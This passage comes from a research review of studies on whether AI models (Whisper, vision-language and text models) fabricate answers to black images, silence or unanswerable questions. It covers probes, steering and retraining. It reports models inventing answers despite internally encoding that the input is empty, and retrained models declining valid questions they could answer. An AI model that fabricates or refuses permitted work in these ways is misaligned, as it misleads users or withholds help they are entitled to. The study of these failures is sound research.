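|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 2% | 24% | 8% | 16% |
| 14B | 0% | 30% | 16% | 80% |
| 32B | 4% | 56% | 24% | 96% |

Without instructions, all three models failed on almost every unanswerable question, so the test could hardly have shown an effect of size. With instructions, the 32B model did more than twice as well as the 1.5B model. The difference was even larger for nonexistent sources, where the smallest model barely benefited from the instructions.

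The larger models may have been better at recognizing questions without answers, or they may simply have followed the instruction to decline more readily. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no answerable versions of the same questions. The token limit also affects the comparison, since reasoning models often wrote thousands of tokens on these prompts, and a model still reasoning at 1,000 tokens failed even though it hadn't fabricated anything. Adding answerable questions and letting the models finish would easily fix both problems.

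### Documents that don't contain the answer

Many deployed systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the prompt. The model then has to detect when the retrieved passages are on topic but don't contain the answer.

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests this with questions based on the wiki for the video game Minecraft. Its results, published in October 2026, cover 27 models. The models could search only the wiki as it stood on March 31, 2025, which answers 700 of the 1,000 questions. The other 300 are about facts from pages created later. One of these asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor.

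Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages didn't contain the answer, which counts as a correct abstention. Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning mode on, answered that no such item exists and so it would provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, without the wiki, answered 8 points. The study classifies the Qwen reply as a premise denial, not an abstention, because a model with information only about an older version of the game can't determine whether a new item exists.

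Retrieval raised the average rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions from 17.1% to 56.4% across 40 configurations, which count 13 of the models twice, once with reasoning and once without. In most cases, the models also attempted more of the answerable questions with retrieval, so the retrieved text helped them tell the two kinds of question apart and didn't just make them more cautious.

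Across the 20 models with published weights, correct abstention showed no significant correlation with size (−0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1), while accuracy on answerable questions clearly rose with size (+0.60). Twenty models are too few to settle the matter, since a correlation of −0.24 in a sample that small is compatible with a fairly strong decline or a slight improvement. The sample also mixes model families and generations, and within families the results go in different directions.

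| Model | Correct abstention, no retrieval | Correct abstention, with retrieval | Answerable questions attempted, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 25.7% | 56.7% | 92.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.0% | 57.7% | 97.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.0% | 71.3% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning off | 27.3% | 50.7% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 23.0% | 35.0% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning off | 40.3% | 52.0% | 98.9% |
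| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 21.0% | 52.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning on | 13.2% | 62.9% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 22.2% | 63.4% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning on | 15.6% | 59.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 10.5% | 52.0% | 98.3% |

With retrieval, the 27B Gemma 3 model abstains on more of the unanswerable questions than the 4B model and attempts more of the answerable ones, so it is better at telling the two apart. Qwen3 gets worse with size when reasoning is on. Its correct abstentions fall by about 11 points from 4B to 32B, while its attempts hardly change. Gemma 3's improvement and Qwen3's decline are both larger than we would expect from chance with 300 questions. With reasoning off, Qwen3 shows no steady trend.

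OpenAI's small models show the same inconsistency. With retrieval, GPT-4.1 nano correctly abstained on 60.0% of the unanswerable questions and GPT-4.1 mini on 33.0%. In the next generation, mini abstained more often than nano, with 70.3% for GPT-5 mini and 59.0% for GPT-5 nano. OpenAI hasn't published their sizes, but it sells nano as the smaller model in both generations.

Without retrieval, the largest Gemma model (27B) abstained less than the smallest. It attempted 94.6% of the answerable questions, though its average accuracy on them was 20.6%. This is compatible with the partial-knowledge account, which predicts that fabrication rises at first as a model learns a topic, because these models have little knowledge of Minecraft without the wiki. But the account fits the results only loosely, since the 12B model abstained even less than the 27B and Qwen3 shows no clear pattern across sizes.

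Thakur and colleagues also kept some unanswerable questions that a model could guess correctly by assuming that an older rule applies to a new item, such as whether copper tools accept the same enchantment as iron ones. GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% accuracy on the 300 questions without retrieval, probably through such guesses. Correct guesses still count as failures to abstain. This scoring is fair if the aim is to measure whether models admit uncertainty, but it could penalize a larger model for reasoning well from what it knows.

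### More text and more reasoning

Allowing models to request up to two more searches lowered the average rate of correct abstention from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). In one case, GPT-OSS 120B at first correctly abstained on a question about an unfamiliar creature called a Sulfur Cube. After more searching, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

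With extra searches, the model gets more text but is also asked whether it has enough to answer, so this experiment can't separate the two effects. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered abstention, which suggests that related but irrelevant text is at least part of the problem. Likewise, all ten models tested abstained more often when Thakur and colleagues removed the short story about the player's situation that precedes each question. The story mentions familiar parts of the game, so the search retrieves familiar pages.

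Turning reasoning on had mixed effects on correct abstention. Without retrieval, it significantly lowered the rate in 8 of 13 models, by 14 points on average, and significantly raised it in none. With retrieval, it raised the rate from 35.0% to 63.4% for Qwen3 8B but lowered it from 36.0% to 15.6% for the newer Qwen3.5 27B. Each comparison uses the same weights, so size and training do not differ.

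The scoring rule affects this result. In tests without retrieval where reasoning lowered abstention, most of the lost abstentions became premise denials. Kirichenko and colleagues would generally count a reply that challenges the premise as an abstention. When Thakur and colleagues reran their analysis with premise denials counted as abstentions, their findings on reasoning changed but those on retrieval held. A model that wrongly insists an item doesn't exist has arguably noticed a problem, but it still gives the user false information.

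### Questions about radiology reports

Hospital records are a more realistic test, because the people asking don't know in advance whether the record has the answer. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) tested 13 models in October 2026 on 614 questions about 104 reports. Physicians wrote the questions from the referral before seeing the report, and 154 of the questions had no answer in it. Each model had to copy the words that answered the question or mark it as unanswerable.

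The study reports how often models answered unanswerable questions and how often they declined answerable ones. Three pairs of models can be compared by size.

| Smaller → larger model | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B → 120B | 16.2% → 13.0% | 14.1% → 15.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout → Maverick | 26.0% → 22.7% | 10.0% → 6.1% |
| Ministral 3 14B → Mistral Large 3 | 18.2% → 16.9% | 20.2% → 13.3% |

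The larger model fabricated less in all three pairs, and in two of them it also declined fewer answerable questions. But the differences in fabrication are only five questions for GPT-OSS, five for Llama and two for Mistral, so chance could easily produce them. The Mistral models also have different names and may differ in more than size. At most, these results suggest that size doesn't do much harm when a model has to state whether each question is answerable.

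The usual overall score on this test would not show most of the variation in fabrication, because it combines abstention with how closely the copied words match the reference answer. Eleven of the 13 models had overall scores between 0.669 and 0.738, but their fabrication rates ranged from 11.7% to 26.0%. If larger models score higher overall, the improvement could therefore come entirely from better copying.

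Sinha and McDonald also added an example of an unanswerable question to a prompt that already had two answerable ones. Twelve of the 13 models then declined more of the answerable questions. Together, the models withdrew 272 answers to answerable questions, about three-quarters of which had been reasonably good. They also gave a net 55 fewer answers to unanswerable questions, and one model accounted for most of that drop. The example mainly made the models more likely to decline, without making them better at telling which questions to decline. Abstain-R1, a model retrained to abstain, showed a similar trade-off in the Minecraft test.

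Checking models against each other worked better. The researchers kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question. This lowered fabrication by 4 percentage points on average, slightly more than the difference between the larger and smaller model in any of the three pairs, and did not detectably change the overall score. Because the rule can only remove answers, it also added some false abstentions. It requires running 13 models for every question.

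## Evidence from inside the models on whether they notice

A chatbot that describes a black image may have failed to detect that the image is black, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. A larger model that fabricates more often has not become worse at recognizing empty inputs if it still separates them from valid ones internally. Because the output looks the same in both cases, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next.

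### What a probe measures

The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations. Researchers run the model on labeled examples, such as clips with and without speech, and save the activations *h* at one layer. The model itself stays unchanged. They then fit a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

*p*(speech) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

is close to 1 for clips with speech and close to 0 for the others, where σ converts any number to a probability. Finally, they measure accuracy on clips they held back. A linear probe like this can only weigh and add numbers, so high accuracy means that the model's own layers have already done most of the work of separating the two groups.

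A probe's high accuracy in separating speech from noise doesn't show which difference it detects. If the speech comes from audiobooks and the noise from street recordings, the probe could succeed by detecting which microphone was used. High accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *Beyond Transcription*, probes on Whisper large-v3's encoder identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy and distinguished four accents with 97.0% accuracy, although a transcript records neither.

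To test whether a model uses information, researchers have to change its activations and see whether the output changes. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, tried this on three vision-language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mostly with yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. In 68% to 91% of the wrong answers, the correct answer was the top-ranked next word at some middle layer. Zhang then replaced activations with ones from a question the model had answered correctly. This corrected the answer in none of 50 pairs for one model, none of 44 for another, and at most one of 50 at any single layer and position for the third. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer has no effect on the output.

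That conclusion is hard to draw from this design because Zhang took the replacement activations from questions with the opposite correct answer. When the model had wrongly said "no", the replacements came from a question whose correct answer was "no", so they would have left the error in place even if they fully controlled the output. The middle layers may also lean toward "yes" whatever the picture shows. They ranked "yes" first in at least 95% of cases where the model wrongly said "no", but ranked "no" first in under 5% of cases where it wrongly said "yes".

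Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, have better evidence that models ignore things they encode. They asked two 7-billion-parameter models about the color, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. Their probe used only activations from the image, which the model computes before it reaches the question. It found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. A probe can also succeed by luck, so they derived a lower bound by comparing its failures on the original images with its failures when the object is harder to see, for example because it is blurred:

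share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (failures on original images ÷ failures on degraded images)

This gives at least 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. Making the models attend more to the object also corrected errors at twice the rate when the probe had found evidence as when it had not. These photographs all contained an answer, but a black image has none, so the most a model can encode is that the image is black.

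### Speech and silence in Whisper

*Beyond Transcription* applied a probe to the decoder of large-v3, using 400 clips of speech and 400 of noise, music and other sounds. The paper focused on non-speech clips that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. The probe separated speech from non-speech perfectly in layers 10 to 28, and with 99.17% accuracy in layer 31.

However, the probe used activations from the last token, after the decoder had written the transcript. Whisper's stock phrases differ greatly from audiobook sentences, so the probe may have distinguished the transcripts rather than the sounds. Probing before the first word would remove this problem. The perfect score is also hard to reconcile with Whisper's own no-speech probability, which comes from the same decoder. Radford and colleagues found that probability too unreliable to use alone.

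*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* probed the encoders of Whisper small and large-v3 to predict which clips would get past Whisper's filter. None of the clips contained speech. The study scored the predictions by AUC, the same kind of ranking score Kadavath and colleagues used, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over layers, the AUC on the pooled test clips was 0.76 for small and 0.77 for large-v3.

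The study also used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a long list of features, only 50 of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature has a single meaning. With these features, the scores were 0.74 for small and 0.80 for large-v3.

These similar scores don't mean that the two sizes recognize silence equally well, because the probe's task didn't involve distinguishing silence from speech. The probe may have learned which noises resemble talking. What it learned was also partly specific to the set of noises used, since a probe for Whisper small trained on one set scored 0.46 on another, slightly worse than guessing.

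### Steering the encoder

The same study then tested whether changing these features changes what gets through the filter. It picked the features with the largest weights in the probe, 25 for small and 10 for large-v3, and shifted each one while Whisper processed a clip:

new value = old value ± α × (average value of that feature)

The sign is chosen to push away from fabrication, and α sets the strength. Researchers call this *steering*. It doesn't alter the model's parameters.

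| | Small | Small, steered | Large-v3 | Large-v3, one layer steered | Large-v3, two layers steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-speech clips that pass the filter | 72.6% | 14.1% | 86.9% | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| Word errors, clean English | 3.50% | 4.45% | 2.11% | 2.38% | 3.70% |
| Word errors, harder English | 10.28% | 11.34% | 4.02% | 4.87% | 7.58% |
| Character errors, Chinese (AISHELL-1) | 26.98% | 92.98% | 10.54% | 39.27% | 66.24% |

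Steering a second layer of large-v3 reduces fabrication by less than two more points and increases English errors by more than half, so steering one layer looks like the better choice. Neither version is usable for Chinese. According to the study, this is partly because the autoencoder had no Chinese speech in its training data and raised the error rate even without steering.

The English results suggest that the encoder carries information that can be used to suppress fabrication without suppressing most speech. But the measure still depends on the filter, which could discard more clips because steering lowered the decoder's confidence in its words, even if the decoder wrote just as many. The starting rate also depends on the clips and the counting rule. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* cites an experiment in which large-v3 wrote text for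 only 40.3% of non-speech inputs. The steering study tuned the steering separately for each model size, so the lower final rate for Whisper small isn't evidence that it recognizes silence better.

### Black images

Hong and Quan probed every layer of nine vision-language models to test whether 1,000 real images could be told apart from 1,000 black ones. In every model, the probe was at least 99% accurate at its best layer. In eight of them, it exceeded 99% from the first layer. In the ninth, Llama-3.2-11B, which takes in the image at a later layer, it reached 100% by layer 4. Yet the share of questions about black images that received committed answers ranged from 1.1% to 99.4% across the models, so a failure to encode the blackness can't explain why some fabricate much more than others.

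When Hong and Quan assigned labels to real images at random as a control, the probe did no better than chance, so it can't separate arbitrary groups. Images of random noise were as easy to detect as black ones, so darkness isn't the only cue. But a near-perfect score in the first layer suggests that the probe needs only some crude property of the image. A model could encode that an image is uniform without encoding that it can't answer the question. A better test would include valid questions about black images, such as what color the image is, so that a probe for blackness alone would fail.

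A model's output may respond only weakly to a black image even when a probe detects the image almost perfectly. The probe worked as reliably on Molmo2-4B as on the other models, but sentences such as "The image is completely black" gained less probability on average in Molmo2-4B than in any other model. The gain fell short of Hong and Quan's threshold in 42.8% of cases, and the model gave committed answers to 99.4% of the questions.

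The probe covered both sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and of Qwen3-VL, and all four models scored at least 99%, so a failure to encode the black image doesn't explain why their fabrication rates differ. With scores this high, the probe can't show whether recognition improves with size. The output measure can still show a difference. The black image raised the log-probability of a sentence about blackness somewhat more in the larger models, by an average of 4.17 versus 3.85 in Qwen2.5-VL and 5.32 versus 4.97 in Qwen3-VL.

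Hong and Quan did not probe Llama-3.2-90B, the model with the clearest increase in fabrication over its smaller version. On the output measure, the black image registered less strongly in the 90B model but still passed their threshold in more than 99% of cases. So by that measure, most of the extra fabrication happened even though the model had registered the black image.

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) also compares a small and a large model, but it looks for answers that a model gives in much the same words whether or not it has the image. A linear probe identified these answers 72% of the time in Ovis2.5-2B and 61% of the time in Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 50% for guessing. Every probed response came from a prompt with an image, so the probe tests whether a model relied on the image, not whether it noticed that one was missing. The models also come from different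 families, so size may not explain the difference.

### Problems without solutions

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on maths problems with missing or contradictory information. One problem was to calculate (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 minus 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3), with ⊗ left undefined. The models were told to answer "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did so for only 21.1% of the unsolvable problems. It invented an answer for 25.0% and was still reasoning at the token limit on the other 53.9%, often repeating that something was missing.

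Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases that had run out of tokens, the models could then say "I don't know". They could also often explain what was wrong, but that test's prompt asked why the question was unanswerable, so the models didn't have to notice this themselves.

Probes trained on models' activations during reasoning distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems more accurately as the reasoning went on, mostly with above 80% accuracy by the end. But by then a model has often written that information is missing, and the probe may have detected those words. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) avoids this problem by probing at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. It tested six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. On maths problems and questions about documents,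 the probe did much better than a classifier that used only the frequency of words in the question. For questions whose answers nobody knows, vocabulary alone was enough to distinguish them from answerable questions.

Liu and colleagues also intervened when their probe indicated that a problem was probably unsolvable. They inserted an instruction telling the model to stop and say "I don't know" if any necessary information was missing.

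| Model | Unsolvable: said "I don't know" | With intervention | Solvable: answered correctly | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

The 14B version of R1-Distill-Qwen began 16 points ahead of the 7B version and ended less than half a point ahead. The gap between the Qwen3 models also shrank. On a second set of easier problems, the 7B model ended 17 points ahead. This suggests that the smaller models could pick out most of the same problems as the larger ones but acted on that recognition less often. But the instruction was forceful and may have hidden real differences in recognition. The models lost few correct answers on solvable problems when given it, so they weren't just declining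 everything.

Experiments that directly alter activations offer some evidence that models use this kind of signal. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on answerable questions from the average on unanswerable ones. Adding or removing this direction changed how readily two open models abstained from answering.

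### Confidence is a different signal

A model might also abstain whenever it has little confidence in its answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether this would identify unanswerable questions in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Wagner trained classifiers on two kinds of input: the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and the model's activations at the end of the question. The table gives the classifiers' AUC.

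| Model | Answerable or not, from confidence | Answerable or not, from activations | False premise or not, from activations | Right or wrong answer, from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

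Confidence hardly distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions at any model size. It better predicts whether the answer to an answerable question is right, with scores between 0.64 and 0.84. A system that abstains below a confidence threshold would therefore catch many of its mistakes but still answer many unanswerable questions.

The scores near 0.98 overstate what the models encode, because the unanswerable questions in this set are often philosophical and use different vocabulary from the answerable ones. A classifier that only counts words in the question reaches 0.87. The false-premise column is more informative because its questions all come from one Reddit forum, and counting words scores only 0.59. The activations still contain a moderate signal on those questions.

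Telling a model to look for false premises wasn't enough to make it use that signal well. Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions, and it objected to 74% of the questions that had one and 57% of those that didn't. When a probe decided which questions got the instruction, the rates fell to 42% and 14%. With equal numbers of each kind of question, the share of objections that were warranted rose from about 56% to 75%. This suggests that a lack of permission to object was only part of the problem.

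The three Qwen2.5 models offer the best comparison across sizes. From 3 to 14 billion parameters, the false-premise score barely changes (0.69, 0.71, 0.71), while the score for predicting a right answer rises from 0.59 to 0.86. The samples are small and Wagner compressed the larger models, but a rise that large is unlikely to be noise. Larger models in this range seem to encode more about whether they will answer correctly, but about the same amount about whether the question rests on a mistake. These results don't suggest that recognition gets worse with size.

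These studies don't make the equivalent comparison for speech, because the only probe that separates speech from non-speech used Whisper large-v3 alone. Probing the five Whisper sizes that share their training data, on the same clips and before the first word of output, would show whether the larger ones fail to detect silence or detect it and produce text anyway. The image probes also don't compare sizes on absent pictures or on wrong pictures of the right kind, which are harder to detect than a black rectangle.

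## Retraining experiments and their costs

Retraining a model without adding parameters can test whether its size kept it from staying silent on empty inputs. Comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of size. If the retrained model learns to stay silent on empty inputs and still handles valid ones, its size was not the obstacle. Fixed-size models have learned to decline far more often in audio, images and text, and how much their performance on valid inputs dropped depended mostly on the training examples.

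### Three attention heads in Whisper

Each layer of Whisper large-v3's decoder has 20 attention heads, which control how much the layer draws on each of the words already written. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) switched off the same-numbered head in every layer, one number at a time, and counted how many of 8,732 clips of city sounds still produced any text. The unmodified model wrote something for 99.97% of them, and more than half the time it was just "so". Switching off head 1 lowered the rate by over 30 percentage points. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together lowered it to 24.10%.

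Wang and colleagues conclude that these three heads cause over 75% of the hallucinations, but the effects of switching off heads aren't additive. Switching off a fourth head raised the rate again, to 28.91%, and switching off heads 1 and 11 together worked less well than switching off head 1 alone. They also describe 12 other heads as robust to noise because switching them off raised the rate. But the rate had almost no room to rise, because the unmodified model had left only about three clips blank.

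Switching heads off also harms transcription. With all three off, the word error rate on clean read speech rose from 2.12% to 3.57%. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the heads and retrained them on 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. After five passes through the data, the retrained Whisper had a word error rate of 2.19% and wrote text for 15.51% of the city sounds. That is close to the 13.52% for Conformer-CTC, which, unlike Whisper, has no decoder that continues a text. Conformer-CTC labels each slice of sound separately and can label a slice as blank.

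A decoder retrained in full on the same audio wrote text for 0.01% of the city sounds after three passes, but its word error rate on speech was 100%, the same as that of a recognizer that returns nothing.

The 15.51% is probably somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose the heads and the number of passes using the same clips they used to calculate it. The word error rates come from audiobooks, where the speech is long and clear. A short phrase in a quiet room would be a harder test of whether the retrained model leaves real speech untranscribed.

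### Teaching silence and speech together

Many newer speech recognizers learn from transcripts written by Whisper, known as pseudo-labels. Their developers usually filter out invented transcripts before training. Zolkepli argues that this cleans up the data but doesn't fix the fault, because the filter removes the clips that could teach the new model what to do when nobody speaks.

Speech collections have few clips without speech to begin with, because their compilers keep only the spoken parts of recordings. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which large-v3 looped or wrote words where a separate detector found no speech. Such clips made up 0.41% of GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and YouTube audio cut to speech, and 54.70% of AudioSet, a collection of uncut YouTube audio. A model trained on filtered pseudo-labels therefore has almost no training examples whose correct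 output is empty.

The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test it by training a model with and without the filter. There is also some evidence against it. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that Distil-Whisper, which learned from filtered pseudo-labels, hallucinated less than Whisper on long recordings. Those recordings contain speech, however, so the finding is weak evidence about silence.

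Developers can supply the missing examples by adding noise with empty transcripts to the training data. Mesolitica included such audio when it retrained turbo. The retrained model wrote words for 9.3% of non-speech sounds other than room tone and music, compared with 80.7% for the original. But it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, and it returned nothing for 58.0% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated.

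Mesolitica's focus on Malay complicates that comparison, but Zolkepli's own experiment is better controlled. Zolkepli retrained large-v3 with 33 different settings, each on two sets of data. In the first set of 36,183 clips, 77% were noise, music or silence with an empty transcript, and the rest were speech. The second set added 22,845 clips of synthetic voices speaking phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", so the model had to learn when to write those words as well as when to leave them out.

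Adding the spoken phrases made the model write words on fewer voice-free clips in 31 of the 33 pairs and recover more spoken phrases in 32. The original large-v3 wrote words on 99.9% of these voice-free clips, recovered 69.8% of the phrases and had a word error rate of 3.5%. Each cell below shows the result without the added phrases, then with them.

| Pair of retrained models | Words on voice-free clips | Spoken phrases recovered | Word errors, clean English |
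|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with the median reduction | 92.5% → 80.7% | 59.1% → 79.8% | 3.5% → 3.5% |
| Pair with Zolkepli's preferred model | 15.0% → 47.8% | 51.1% → 82.7% | 4.1% → 4.1% |
| Pair with the quietest model | 7.1% → 24.1% | 29.2% → 81.6% | 11.3% → 4.7% |

The last two rows are the exceptions, where adding phrases made the model write more on voice-free audio. They are also the only settings at which training on the first set of data made the model mostly silent, and in both cases it missed much more speech than the original model did.

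In the other pairs, models trained on the second set wrote less over noise than models trained on the first. Every run trained on 16,000 clips, which included about 7,500 empty examples for the second set and about 12,300 for the first, so the improvement did not come from training on more silence.

Zolkepli reports that the phrases reduced invented words in all 30 pairs with a word error rate of at most 4.0%. But that limit excludes the pair with the preferred model, whose error rate is 4.1%. Retraining reduced the number of room-tone clips on which the preferred model wrote words from 26 of 42 to one, but the model still wrote words on nearly half of the real voice-free clips.

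These results come from one author's benchmark, with one random seed per setting. They agree across so many settings that chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the same speech synthesizers produced both the added training phrases and the test phrases, so some of the gain in recovery may come from familiarity with synthetic voices. All the retrained models also did worse than the original on a test of 58 languages, with the average character error rate rising from 30.5% to at least 38.1%.

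The number of retrained parameters mattered less than where they were. Most of the 33 settings used adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original ones unchanged. With the spoken phrases included, models with adapters on only the attention parts still wrote words on at least 76.2% of voice-free clips. Extending the adapters to the feed-forward parts, which process each position separately, lowered the rate in all 15 comparisons. The rate was 69.5% with one such extended adapter of 14.4 million parameters, but 89.6% with an attention-only adapter of 62.9 million.

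This is hard to reconcile with Calm-Whisper, which changed only attention heads and improved much more. But the two studies used different clips and training settings, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* notes that Calm-Whisper has no public checkpoint to test. That paper's own method steers the decoder without retraining. It cut large-v3's hallucination rate on city sounds from 76.08% to 2.74%, but it also discarded 2.86% of clean speech clips.

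### Black and wrong images

For images, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* proposes a two-stage recipe called TIDE. The recipe is based on the paper's argument that a model trained only on valid images will, when given an invalid one, answer as if it had seen a likely valid image.

The first stage trains the projector, the part that passes image features to the language model. For each question, the projector gets the correct image and four wrong ones, and the training computes a similarity score *s* between the question and each image. The loss is

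−log [exp(*s*₀/0.2) / Σ exp(*s*ₖ/0.2)]

where *s*₀ is the correct image's score and the sum covers all five. If the projector can't tell the images apart, the five scores are equal and the loss is log 5, or about 1.61. The loss falls as the correct image pulls ahead.

The second stage trains adapters in the language model on 3,000 questions, each in the same four versions as the paper's test questions. The target is the correct answer for the valid image and a refusal for the black image and the two wrong images.

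The second stage accounts for nearly all of the reduction in fabrication. The first stage alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fabrication rate on invalid images from 45.0% to 72.6%. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the second stage alone reduced the rate from 38.0% to 7.3%, and both stages together reduced it to 5.2%. The paper also proves that minimizing a related contrast rules out models that ignore the image, but training with that contrast left fabrication near its original level. The recipe's success is therefore better evidence for training on invalid images than for the theory behind the first stage.

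Ten base models were retrained with the recipe, three of them with more than one random seed, for 15 configurations in total. Fabrication on invalid images fell in all of them, from a range of 45.0–88.2% to a range of 2.9–18.1%. It also fell on subjects left out of training. In runs that each omitted one of the ten domains and used only the second stage of the recipe, fabrication on the omitted domain averaged 9.0%, compared with 45.0% for the original model.

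The paper's ablations, which changed only the training examples, show which examples mattered. They used only the second stage and were run on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Training examples | Black image: fabricated | Same-domain wrong image: fabricated | Other-domain wrong image: fabricated | Valid image: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
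| Valid and black | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four kinds | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Valid, plus refusals of unanswerable questions about valid images | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

The third row is probably the clearest evidence in this literature that a model doesn't need to be large to recognize an empty input. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to decline every question about a black image without declining any about valid images. But a black image is very easy to recognize, and the model trained on the same kind of blank image used in the test. It also didn't learn anything general about missing evidence, since it still answered 91.6% of questions about wrong images.

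The last row shows that practice at refusing isn't enough. The model learned the same refusal sentence, but only for questions that a valid image couldn't answer, and it still described black images. Two further seeds gave similar results. Random wrong images worked about as well as wrong images from the same domain.

### The cost on valid images

A version of InternVL3-8B had the lowest fabrication rate of the 15 configurations, 2.9%, but it also declined 44.3% of questions about valid images. Its accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. With a different random seed, the same model fabricated answers for 13.5% of invalid images and declined 6.2% of questions about valid ones.

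Qwen2.5-VL-7B varied in the same way. Its four seeds produced fabrication rates of 14.4%, 12.1%, 5.8% and 5.5%, with false-abstention rates of 3.5%, 7.1%, 25.0% and 23.8%, respectively. A company that trained one copy with the same recipe could get a model that declines about 4% of valid questions or one that declines 25%.

Most of this variation between seeds is in how readily the model answers, not in how well it tells valid images from invalid ones. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tested this by raising or lowering the score of the first token in the refusal sentence. On a development set, two of the seeds had fabrication rates of 6.0% and 14.1%. When the score was adjusted so that each declined at most 10% of valid questions, the rates were 10.3% and 11.9%. Developers can therefore correct much of the imbalance without retraining, though they need valid examples to set the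 adjustment.

### The same recipe at three sizes

The paper also applied the recipe to three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. The 7B model was run with four seeds and the two larger models with only the first of those, so the table shows the 7B run with that seed separately.

| Qwen2.5-VL | Fabrication, all invalid images | Fabrication after training, same-domain wrong images | False abstention after training |
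|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, average of four seeds | 45.0% → 9.4% | 24% | 14.8% |
| 7B, first seed | 45.0% → 14.4% | 35% | 3.5% |
| 32B | 38.6% → 10.5% | 28% | 6.5% |
| 72B | 28.1% → 10.1% | 26% | 4.6% |

Before retraining, the 72B model fabricated about 17 points less than the 7B model. After retraining, its fabrication rate was slightly above the 7B average. The larger models also declined fewer valid questions than the 7B average, but the 7B seeds differ from one another by more than that gap. The fairest comparison for the 72B model is with the first 7B seed, because their false-abstention rates were about the same. The 72B model fabricated about 4 points less than that seed, so size may still help somewhat with discrimination, but retraining the 7B model made a difference of about 31 points.

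Neither larger size nor training reduces fabrication much when the model is given a wrong image from the same domain. Models of all three sizes still fabricated about a quarter of the time or more in these cases.

Reversing the two stages raised fabrication to an average of 55.0% at 7B but lowered it to 6.0% at 32B and 2.3% at 72B. Low fabrication rates from the reversed order can be misleading, though, because on InternVL3-8B they came with false-abstention rates of 42% and 50%.

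### Rewarding a small model for "I don't know"

The text experiment closest to these is Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model that Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, built from Qwen2.5-3B. They first trained it on 4,600 worked examples and then used reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. It earned these rewards, plus a point for correct formatting:

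| Question | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
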